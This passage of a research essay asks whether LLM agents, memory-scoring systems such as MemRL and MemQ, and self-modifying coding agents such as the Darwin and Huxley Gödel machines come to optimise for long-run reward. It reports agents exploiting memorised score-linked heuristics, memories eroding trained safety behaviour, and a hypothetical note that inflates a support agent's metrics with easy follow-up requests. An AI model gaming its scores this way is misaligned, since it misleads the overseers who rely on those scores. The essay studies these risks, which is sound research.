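When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market paid, and gave them no feedback or memory. They ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each time, and added a neutral condition in which the program removed two agents at random each round.

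| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The average agent in the token market lost 209 units in the first round, enough to bankrupt it by the fifth if the losses continued at that rate. Prompts that made the model write less therefore spread, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving prompt descended from a single founder. The winning prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it could work through the sums only in its visible answer, and when it followed these instructions it got them wrong. In the neutral condition, rewording alone seemed, if anything, to raise accuracy,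 so the collapse in accuracy came from selection.

The silence is good evidence that the agents followed the text, because a model focused on giving the right answer would have ignored the demand for silence. It isn't evidence that a model will knowingly give up reward, because the agents didn't know what was rewarded, and a model that counts obeying its system prompt as immediate success would have behaved the same way. The silence also didn't sacrifice a present benefit for a future one, since writing less saved money immediately.

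An older experiment did involve giving something up. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets double that amount. No pair meets twice, so a donor can gain later only if other agents see its record and reward it. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy and reread it before every donation. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

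Over ten generations, average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. In the example strategies, Claude's opening donation rose from 40% to 62%, and GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%. Both models had the same selector, so the result depended on what each model would write and do, as the objection predicts. It also depended on the starting point. The three Claude runs that became cooperative began with average donations of 50% or more, and the two that did not began at 44% and 47%.

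Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that Claude tends to write more generous strategies each time, with selection adding little. They also told every agent to maximise its wealth at the end of the game, so their experiment did not test a myopic model.

### What models do when they can see the payoffs

Models look less like pure text-followers when the prompt states the payoffs, though the evidence conflicts. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language models' behaviour in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma changed predictably with the payoffs, and that it fitted a formal model of the game better when they reasoned for longer. The GPT model in that study defected no matter how similar to itself the prompt made the other player seem, as a present-maximising model with no unusual beliefs would. By contrast, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*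 (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices changed little with the payoffs and were often more cooperative than self-interest would suggest.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in this game and easily swayed by extra information in the prompt, such as whether the other player is a friend or a diplomatic partner. That last finding is the most relevant here because a stored note is also extra information in the prompt.

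These results suggest that current systems are closer to the text-following kind in ordinary agent work, where the prompt contains instructions and examples but no table of rewards. This is only a tendency, and the link with longer reasoning suggests that it may weaken as models calculate more. A direct test would put the true payoff table and the note "always cooperate" in the same prompt, tell the model that only the present turn counts, and record its moves.

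A model can also follow a note to varying degrees. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this by replaying decisions. After each task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent picked out the steps that had mattered most and wrote a note about each. The program then returned to the same decision and compared the model's action probabilities with and without the note. It measured the change as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits for identical probabilities to 1 bit for no overlap. The divergence was close to 0 for most of the 2,785 notes. A minority moved the model substantially, some towards actions that had worked and others towards actions that had failed.

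Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on what a weak note can achieve. If B is the gap in expected return between the best and worst available actions, a note changes the expected return of that decision by at most

$$B\sqrt{2\ln 2\; M}$$

At M = 0.01 this is about 12% of the gap. The return includes all later rewards in the task, so a longer scoring horizon does not help a note that leaves behaviour unchanged. The proof concerns the probabilities of complete actions, but the ALFWorld measurements used only the first word of an action, so the measured values cannot be used in it directly. A small shift doesn't prove that the model is resistant to notes, because many notes probably restate what it would have done anyway.

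### False entries that stay in memory

The false-note argument also depends on untrue text entering an archive and affecting what the model does there. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was correct.

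| What enters the memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every attempt | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Attempts a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The figures are success rates. Storing every attempt did worse than storing nothing new, because an agent that copies a mistake then stores the copy. To check this explanation on the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored output with the correct one. A performance gap between the two versions appeared immediately, and it widened over time when the memory stored every attempt or those a language model approved.

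Both kinds of myopic model would copy in this way. A text-following model continues the pattern it is shown, and a present-maximising model that can't tell good records from bad ones may reasonably treat a past attempt as evidence of what works. The copying is therefore weak evidence of which kind a model is, but it supports the premise that models often accept stored text without checking it.

Deleting a false entry may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule could return. The agent acts on the rule, the memory stores a record of its actions, and a model that later draws lessons from the record writes the rule down again. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule. In most of six settings, rules derived from records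 made under a suspect rule were suspect more often than other rules, by up to 55 points. This is only an association. A rule may look bad because the agent retrieves it on hard tasks, and the two groups of rules may differ in other ways.

The more direct comparison is between agents that stored their own guidance and agents that discarded it after one use. The agents that discarded it did better in all four settings. With the model Llama-4-Scout, the success rate in ALFWorld was 54.7% for agents that discarded their guidance and 26.7% for those that stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

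In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong instructions. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in a simulated set of phone and computer apps, and succeeded on 23% without instructions, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. This is weak evidence that the model follows useful instructions but ignores wrong ones, because it solved only about seven tasks without instructions, which left few successes that wrong ones could turn into failures. The difference between 23% and 20% is about one task.

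Stored experience can also weaken behaviour that developers trained into a model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories; in one case, safety stayed stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Some agents also exploited simple rules of thumb from memory that had been associated with high scores. A note can get such a score for reasons other than the truth or usefulness of its advice, and the false-note argument relies on the same possibility.

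In these studies, however, false entries lasted because nothing removed them or because their scores were wrong. None shows a false entry lasting because it made the model give up reward now for more later.

Checking notes before storing them helps, but some checks could still let the false note through. Yin and colleagues stored a note only if it noticeably shifted the model towards an action that had turned out well or away from one that had turned out badly. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld to 96.27%, against 92.54% for the best of ten other methods, and the agent kept 41% fewer notes than if it had stored them all. But the agent itself judges which actions turned out well, after seeing the whole attempt. In the payoff game, the agent could easily count cooperation as a success, and the false note would then pass the check because it makes the model cooperate.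 To keep that note out, a check has to compare the note's figure for today's reward with the reward that each move actually brings today.

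## Do systems that score a frozen model's memories optimise for the long run?

In the payoff game, selection favoured cooperation when a note's later effects counted towards that note's own score. In a working system, the formula that updates the scores shows whether later effects count. MemRL and a successor, MemQ, both keep the language model frozen and learn a value for each stored memory. MemRL counts only the result of the current task, while MemQ also credits a memory for what is achieved by later memories that it helped the agent write.

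### MemRL counts one task at a time

MemRL's rule moves a memory's value towards r, the reward of the task in which the model read it. Zhang and colleagues also give a longer form, in which the value moves towards this sum instead:

$$r + \gamma \max_{m'} Q(s', m')$$

Here s′ is the next request and m′ ranges over the memories that could serve it, so the term with γ adds the value of the best memory for that request. Zhang and colleagues treat every task as the last one, "to balance complexity and performance", which removes this term and is equivalent to setting γ to 0. They leave multi-step updates to future work.

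They also prove that if the model and the mix of tasks stay fixed, the expected value of a memory approaches the average reward of the tasks in which the model reads it. This average excludes later tasks in which the model doesn't read that memory. Suppose a memory helps the agent write an excellent new memory, which the agent then uses to solve next week's tasks. Those successes don't raise the older memory's value unless the model reads it alongside the new one.

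A single task can still contain many turns. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the agent acts many times before it succeeds or fails, and a memory's value reflects the whole attempt. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of tasks each system solved at least once in ten passes. MemRL led MemP, its strongest rival, by 6.2 points in ALFWorld and in operating-system tasks, but by only 3.6 and 2.5 points on two benchmarks that need a single answer. They conclude that MemRL is most useful for checking whole sequences of actions. The comparison leaves out the database tasks, where MemRL led by 0.6 points and MemP already solved 96.6%.

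MemRL's selector therefore accounts for later turns within a task, but not for later tasks. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, individual turns have no scores to sacrifice, so a system could only sacrifice present score by accepting a lower score on one task to score higher on later ones.

MemRL learned even though it ignored later tasks. Across all five benchmarks, it solved 79.8% of tasks at least once, compared with 76.0% for MemP and 74.3% for ten attempts without memory. When Zhang and colleagues froze the archive and tested both systems on new tasks from four of the benchmarks, MemRL succeeded on 79.4% and MemP on 76.6%.

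### MemQ passes credit back to older memories

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with MemRL, starts from the fact that memories give rise to other memories. When the agent finishes a task, it writes a new memory, and MemQ records the memories that were in the model's context at the time as the new memory's parents. These records form a family tree in which a memory can have several parents and every link runs from an older memory to a newer one.

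After a task with reward R, MemQ computes an error for each memory m that the model read:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\, Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m)$$

It then changes the value of m by αδ, and the value of an ancestor d generations further back by

$$\alpha\,(\gamma\lambda)^d\,\delta$$

The trace decay λ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much of the error travels back. If several routes lead to the same ancestor, MemQ averages their contributions and then caps the size of the change. In the experiments, it followed the links back at most four generations.

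When γ is 0, the rule reduces to MemRL's, because the error no longer includes the new memory's value and nothing is passed back to any ancestor.

*When to Forget* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that delayed credit makes sense for retrieved memories. The standard methods pass credit back along a sequence of actions, but an agent retrieves several memories at once, so they have no sequence. That is true within a single retrieval, but MemQ relies on the order in which the agent wrote its memories.

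### One success under both rules

Suppose the model reads memory a during one task and the agent then writes memory b. The model reads b during the next task, and the agent writes c. The model reads c during a third task, which succeeds with a reward of 1, and the agent writes d. Let every value be 0.5 before the third update, with α = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the settings Liao and colleagues used on two of their benchmarks.

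Under MemRL's rule, c's score rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15. The other two scores do not change, because the model did not read those memories in the third task.

Under MemQ's rule, d starts with the average value of its parents, here c's 0.5. The error is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.75, so c rises by 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. The rise is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each generation back, so b rises by 0.09 and a by 0.036. There is only one route to each memory, and the example assumes that the cap is not reached.

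| Memory | Before | MemRL, after success | MemQ, after success | MemQ, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.425 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.536 | 0.488 |

The outcome of the third task makes a difference of 0.048 to the value of a under MemQ and no difference under MemRL.

Each update changes a memory's value only slightly, but Liao and colleagues prove that if MemQ processes a fixed set of records repeatedly, that value settles at the memory's average reward plus γ times the average value of its children. Suppose the tasks with a and b failed, the task with c succeeded, and d has a value of 0. With γ at 0.5, c settles at 1, b at 0.5 and a at 0.25. With γ at 0, c would still settle at 1, but a and b would settle at 0.

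A rival memory x succeeds in one task out of five and has no useful descendants, so its value is 0.2. When a and x are equally similar to a request, a selector with γ = 0 picks x, and one with γ = 0.5 picks a. The choice switches when γ² exceeds 0.2, at a γ of about 0.45. By picking a, the system trades some chance of success now for a better chance two generations later, as the weak sense of "non-myopic optimizer" requires. Only the selector's γ differs between the two cases. The frozen model is the same in both and needs no information about later tasks.

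The trace decay doesn't affect the values' final levels in this proof, but it does affect how they get there, which may matter a good deal in practice. When the agent writes d, d has no record of its own, and its value of 0.5 is copied from c. The term γQ(d) therefore contains no information about the future. It becomes informative only if MemQ processes the record again after d has proved good or bad. Credit passed back from later tasks, however, always comes with an actual result.

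Even with γ above 0, a memory's value is not the total of its future benefits, in three respects:

- MemQ measures distance in generations, not in time. A child that the model first reads after a thousand other tasks counts as much as one that it reads in the next task.
- The values are averages. If a child helps in a hundred tasks, its parent gains no more than if the child had helped equally well in one.
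- A memory earns credit for having been in front of the model, whether or not the model made use of it. Most of the notes that Yin and colleagues measured in ALFWorld barely changed the model's choices, so some of this credit probably goes to memories that contributed nothing.

### Did counting later memories help?

Liao and colleagues compared MemQ with six alternatives on eight benchmarks, using the same frozen model for every method within each benchmark. The models ranged from the small Gemma-4-E4B to DeepSeek-v4-flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On the five benchmarks that involve writing code or acting through tools, each system built up its archive by going through one set of tasks ten to forty times. Liao and colleagues then tested each system's archive from its best pass on held-out tasks.

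The table gives success rates on the held-out tasks, with standard deviations across runs. The last column shows how many points MemQ lost with γ set to 0.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | MemRL | MemQ | Loss at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifelongAgentBench (operating system) | 150 | 74.44 ± 1.02 | 74.67 ± 0.67 | not tested |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35 | 45.71 ± 2.86 | 51.43 ± 2.86 | 5.72 |
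| BFCL (function calls) | 100 | 60.07 ± 2.29 | 62.38 ± 1.71 | 2.43 |
| DSBench (data science) | 116 | 42.53 ± 0.99 | 47.70 ± 0.50 | 3.73 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 120 | 43.17 ± 2.36 | 44.69 ± 2.36 | not tested |
| Average | | 53.18 | 56.17 | |

The 95% interval for MemQ's average is 54.98 to 57.37, just above MemRL's, which ends at 54.44. It overlaps slightly with the interval for MemP, which averaged 53.65 and was the strongest rival on held-out tasks. These intervals account for differences between runs but not for chance in which tasks ended up in the test, and that chance matters when a benchmark has only 35 tasks.

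Nearly three quarters of MemQ's lead over MemRL comes from LiveCodeBench and DSBench. On LiveCodeBench, the lead of 5.72 points amounts to two problems. On DSBench, the lead is about six tasks, far more than the spread between runs, but the two systems gave new memories different starting values. MemRL started them at 0, whereas MemQ started them at the average of their parents' values, or at 0.66 if they had no parents. The same difference affects the AutomationBench comparison.

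Starting values can matter as much as the discount factor. Liao and colleagues changed only MemQ's starting values, replacing inheritance with a fixed value of 0.5. Held-out success fell to 45.71% on LiveCodeBench, the same as MemRL's, and to 60.73% on BFCL, within a point of MemRL's. Setting the discount factor, γ, to 0 while keeping inheritance has almost the same effect on these two benchmarks. Either the two features work only together, or the tests are too small to separate their effects.

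Comparing MemQ with itself at γ = 0 therefore gives better evidence about whether the selector is foresighted than comparing it with MemRL. MemQ did worse at γ = 0 on all three benchmarks, by about two tasks each on LiveCodeBench and BFCL and four on DSBench. Only the DSBench loss is much larger than the spread of the full system. If γ made no difference, MemQ would still do worse on all three one time in eight. This is moderate evidence that counting later memories helps on new tasks, but not enough to say by how much.

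The evidence is stronger on tasks that the systems had practised. In the final pass, MemQ succeeded on 71.50% and MemRL on 67.27%, and MemQ led on all five benchmarks by more than either system's standard deviation. The caveat about starting values also applies here, because with the fixed value of 0.5, MemQ scored 70.60% on BFCL in the final pass, slightly below MemRL's 71.27%.

Setting λ to 0 while keeping γ in place lowered scores by 8.57 points on LiveCodeBench, 4.41 on BFCL and 4.88 on DSBench, more than setting γ to 0 did. That would make sense if a newly written memory's value mostly reflects its parents' values, so that most of the information about the future comes through the credit passed back. However, the two sets of losses differ by only one or two tasks per benchmark.

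Putting more weight on the future did not always help. On the practice tasks of LiveCodeBench, with λ at 0.95, success was about 63% with γ at 0.5 and about 56% with γ at 0.9. At the higher γ, an ancestor four generations back still receives 53% of the error. With λ at 0.3, it receives about 0.5%, and the marked decline at γ = 0.9 disappeared. The decline therefore seems to come from large amounts of credit reaching distant ancestors, many of which may have had little to do with the result. Results on BFCL were best with γ between 0.8 and 1. On DSBench, they were equally good at 0.5 and 0.9 and worse at 0.3.

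MemQ beat the best competing method by 0.19 to 0.84 points on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Liao and colleagues suggest that these questions are largely self-contained, so experience from earlier tasks is less likely to help.

None of these experiments directly measured whether a system sacrifices immediate success for later success. Liao and colleagues report that on AutomationBench, a memory's value correlated at 0.64 with success on the task at hand. This shows that the values are informative, but values that tracked only immediate success should predict it at least as well. A direct test could collect the requests for which MemQ's values and MemRL's values rank different memories highest, and try each request with both memories. If MemQ sacrifices immediate success for later success, its choices should do worse on the request at hand and lead to better memories afterwards.

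### Where other systems stop counting

An earlier system, REMEMBERER, counted later rewards, but only within a task. *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which was built around a frozen GPT-3.5 model. Its archive stores situations, actions and a value for each action that includes discounted rewards from later turns up to the end of the task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives a score only after the purchase, an early click therefore receives credit for the purchase it led to. REMEMBERER completed 39% of 100 shopping tasks, compared with 36% for ReAct, a method without such a memory, and 29% for the model alone.

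REMEMBERER also puts the stored values into the prompt, where the model reads, for example, that a certain click is worth 1.0. That number is a long-run value, and the click earns nothing by itself. A model that maximises present reward would choose the click if it mistook the number for immediate reward. It would then be working towards a later reward that it doesn't value. This could happen even if every statement in the archive were true.

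Like MemRL, other systems count results only up to the end of the current task. *CHIME* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate archives for planning and for carrying out plans. After each task, the frozen model judges whether the plan or its execution deserves credit for the result. A memory retrieved for the credited stage receives positive feedback if the task succeeded, and one that the model judges misleading receives negative feedback. A memory's value is the running average of this feedback, with no term for later tasks.

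CHIME averaged 34.87% success on held-out tasks with one model, compared with 31.91% for the best rival, and 39.01% with another, compared with 35.33%. It deletes memories that still have a low value after the agent has reused them often enough. Such a rule could delete a memory like memory a in the worked example, which fails in its own task but leads to good successors. CHIME sometimes merges a new lesson into a similar old memory, which can then earn credit from the new lesson's successes. This brings some later effects into the old memory's value without any discount factor.

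*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports the same limitation in its own method for maintaining an archive. An action such as tidying up the memory gets credit only from the current task, not for benefits that appear in later tasks. According to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), the delay between an action and its benefit is the main obstacle in the field, since the value of writing something down may not appear until a hundred steps later. A second survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), suggests eligibility traces, the technique MemQ adapts, as a remedy.

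Whether a system optimises for the long run depends on the update it actually runs, which may leave out long-run value that its formal description includes. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of retrieving a past case as the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next situation and the updated archive. MemRL borrows this framework but drops the future-value term. Liao and colleagues count Memento, too, among the systems whose learning stays local to a single retrieval or memory operation.

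### What if the agent's work changes its later tasks?

MemQ's loop optimises only for the future of its own archive. Liao and colleagues assume that each task is a fresh draw from the same distribution, whatever the agent does or remembers, so the agent's choices change only the archive. (In their formal description, the frozen model is part of the environment and retrieval is the only decision.) A memory's value can therefore include its effect on later memories, but the assumption rules out any effect on which tasks come later.

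The experiments satisfied this assumption by design, since the systems worked through fixed sets of tasks in shuffled order. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) studies a frozen agent in a similar setup, where the environment resets between episodes but the memory persists. In such a setup, the instruction to spend part of every turn writing tests would have no lasting benefit, because each reset would erase the program that the tests protect.

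Deployed agents often lack this separation. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards long-running work that depends on the user, such as coding, research and computer use. A coding agent's changes today affect which faults it must repair next month, and a customer who gets a poor answer may return with a harder problem or not return.

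Neither update rule checks whether tasks come from outside the system. If they don't, the proofs no longer apply as written, but the selector still scores memories. Even MemRL's rule can then favour later results, through the same mechanism that let the Q-learning agents in the 2020 study cooperate although they counted no later reward.

Take a support agent with two notes. "Fix it fast" resolves 80% of requests, and "find the cause" resolves 70%. After a fast fix, however, the customer's next request is harder, and the chance of resolving it is 30 points lower whichever note the model reads. Let h be the share of requests in which a note meets a customer whom it also served last time, and suppose that in the remaining requests both notes meet the same mix of customers. Under MemRL's rule, the advantage of "find the cause" in average reward is

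$$0.3\,h - 0.1$$

It is positive when h is above one third. Retrieval by similarity probably raises h, because a customer's next request tends to resemble the last one and so to retrieve the same note. A selector with γ = 0 could therefore come to select the note that does worse on the present request.

The customers benefit in this example, but the same mechanism can work against them. Suppose a third note tells the model to end every answer by asking the customer to write back and confirm. The confirmations count as new requests and are very easy to resolve. If the note is in use when they arrive, the note's average rises even though nobody has received better help. The news recommender in the 2020 simulation could raise its score in a similar way.

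Under MemQ's rule with γ above 0, the third note can also gain from the easy requests if the model reads one of the note's descendants when they arrive, even if it no longer reads the note itself. A selector built to value its archive correctly could thus begin to reward influence over the tasks, without any change to its formula or to the model. The rule would still not count effects on tasks that only unrelated memories handle.

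Whether this happens in practice is an open question. The benchmark results can't answer it because no memory in them could affect which task came next. One could test it with a coding agent that works on the same program for many tasks. Half of the runs would restore the original program after each task, and half would keep the agent's changes. Each half would include runs with the selector's discount factor, γ, at 0 and runs with it above 0. If notes about writing tests gain value only where the changes persist, the selector is responding to effects on the world. The runs with γ at 0 would show how much of that response occurs even without a positive discount factor.

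## Does selecting prompts and code by score look ahead?

MemRL and MemQ select notes for one agent to read. Other systems select the agent's prompts and program code, often over many generations, or rounds of copying and altering. The number of generations is separate from the scoring horizon, which is how much of the future one score covers, so a long search does not necessarily favour long-run results.

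In the payoff game with a random start and one scored turn, "always defect" beats "always cooperate" by half a point on average. Selection applies that same preference in every generation, so a longer search only makes the archive more uniformly myopic. If each generation doubles the ratio of defecting to cooperating notes, twenty generations change it from 1:1,000 to about 1,000:1.

The length of the search matters more when the selected text helps write its successors. A coding agent can edit its own program, and an agent that edits well may produce better versions of itself. Suppose one branch of agents starts at a success rate of 50% and gains 1 point per generation, while another starts at 44% and gains 3. The second branch is ahead from the fourth generation on, but a selector that keeps only the top scorer drops it at the start. If the selector keeps both branches and sometimes develops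 the weaker one, it can reach the generations where the second branch leads, even though no score includes the performance of later generations.

### The original Gödel machine

The systems below take their names from a theoretical design that does count the whole future. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a rewrite only after proving, from axioms about its hardware, its environment and its goal, that the rewrite brings more utility than leaving the program as it is. A typical utility at time t is the expected sum of all rewards from then until the end of the machine's life at time T:

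$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

There is no discount factor, so a reward in the last step counts as much as one now. Schmidhuber also proves that the rewrites are not greedy. If the program doesn't switch, it continues to search, so the utility of not switching includes any better rewrite the search might find later. Proving that switching now is better than not switching therefore also proves that it is better than waiting.

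Such a machine would accept a period of low reward if it could prove that the later gain was larger. This foresight would make it a non-myopic optimizer in the strong sense. But the machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, which rules out nearly all improvements to a program built around a language model. Whether a new tool helps such a program depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and no set of axioms describes either.

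### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a test. This also shortened the horizon, because the proof covered the machine's whole remaining lifetime, while the test measures only how well the new agent codes now.

The archive holds coding agents. Each is a repository of code that gives a frozen model its instructions, tools and order of work. The first agent had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration adds at most one agent:

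1. The selector picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

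Zhang, Hu and colleagues keep the weaker agents as possible stepping stones, in case a later improvement builds on one of them. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. For an archive of three agents, the formula gives these chances:

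| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent gets a lower weight than an untried agent with a lower score, because each working child reduces an agent's chance of having another. The formula counts children but doesn't include their scores, so an agent gets no credit for good descendants. The first agent's weight would be 0.100 whether all four of its children had solved 60% of their tasks or 10%.

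After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot column below covers only a 50-task subset, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

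| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench used here, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The model was the same at the start and end of the run, so the rise reflects changes to the agent's code, but 50.0% is a poor measure of the agent's programming ability. The full system's result also comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Three runs on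 Polyglot, which was cheaper, averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The last row is the most useful comparison for the question of horizons. That version edits itself and scores its agents as the full system does, but never builds on a weaker agent. It finished about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. In the full system's SWE-bench run, two of the final agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, so a selector that built only on the current best would have abandoned that line.

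The second row supports the idea that editing skill passes down a branch. Results were better when improved agents wrote the modifications than when the first agent wrote them all, and more of the new agents could still edit code (51.3% compared with 32.5%). So a search that scores only present performance can end up with agents that are better at producing later agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues rely on this, because they assume a higher coding score also means greater skill at self-modification, which is itself a coding task.

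The system gives up search effort by spending iterations on weaker parents, but it doesn't give up present score, because it keeps its best agent throughout and the best score in the archive never falls. It also has no estimate of which weak agents are worth that effort. Two agents with the same score and the same number of working children are equally likely to be chosen as parents, however different their prospects. I would call this a bet on variety, since it makes long-run gains possible without selecting for them.

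### Ranking an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, built a selector that does estimate those prospects. They took the name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The selector adds up the tests that an agent and its descendants have passed and divides by the number they have taken:

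$$\text{pooled success} = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests taken in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent P used its one modification to build a better file viewer, which helps immediately. Suppose agent Q used its modification to write tests for its own code, which solves no benchmark task but makes later modifications less likely to break something. Each agent then has two children.

| Agent | Its own tests | Its children's tests | Pooled success |
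|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 and 10 of 20 | 24 of 50, or 48% |
| Q | 4 of 10 | 12 of 20 and 14 of 20 | 30 of 50, or 60% |

Under the Darwin formula, P is 2.7 times as likely as Q to become a parent again, because P has the higher score and both have the same number of children. Ranking by pooled success puts Q ahead of P.

The Huxley selector doesn't simply take the agent with the highest pooled success, because a rate based on few tests could be luck. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

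$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1+\text{passed}),\ \tau(1+\text{failed})\big)$$

and develops the agent with the highest draw. This method, Thompson sampling, gives agents with few tests a wide spread and so an occasional chance to win. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains of it. It starts at 1 and grows, which narrows the spread. At τ = 1, Q's draw beats P's about 88% of the time, and with half the budget left the figure is about 95%. The children are candidates as well, and the one that passed 14 of 20 would usually beat both its parent and P.

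The system also separates creating agents from testing them. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is at most the number of tests so far raised to the power 0.6, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Otherwise it runs another test, usually on an agent that has done well so far. Strong descendants therefore get more tests and count for more in the pooled rate, which moves that rate towards the success rate of the best agents in the clade.

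A grandchild's test counts as much as a child's, whereas in MemQ credit shrinks with each generation. But the pooled rate only records past results. An agent with no descendants yet is rated on its own score alone, and one whose branch has done well keeps its high rate even if the possible improvements have run out. Selection therefore relies on productive branches staying productive. This meets the weak sense of "non-myopic optimizer" if the score given up is that of the agent chosen as parent, but extrapolating from past results is not the foresight that the strong sense requires.

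### How poor a guide is the present score?

Wang, Piękos and colleagues measured how well each selector's ranking of agents matched the later results of their branches. After a run, they correlated the selector's estimate for each agent with the highest success rate among that agent's descendants. They included a third system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best agent so far. Because the pooled rate includes descendants, it could have matched that highest rate trivially. They therefore excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant from the pooled rate.

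| Selector | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, Huxley's lead shrinks a lot on SWE-bench (0.51, against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for Darwin) and grows on Polyglot (0.87, against 0.27 and 0.36). Each figure also comes from the system's own family tree, so differences between the trees may explain some of the gap. The figures do show that an agent's present score is a weak guide to its descendants' scores, but it is less clear how much better the pooled rate is.

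The final agents differed less. Every system started from the same agent and ran 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley system solved two more tasks than the Darwin system on SWE-bench. SICA began to fail partway through because its requests no longer fitted in the model's context window. The large reduction in processor time comes at least partly from running tests and modifications in parallel, which is unrelated to the scoring horizon. The Huxley system changed both how it tests agents and how it ranks them, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from counting descendants.

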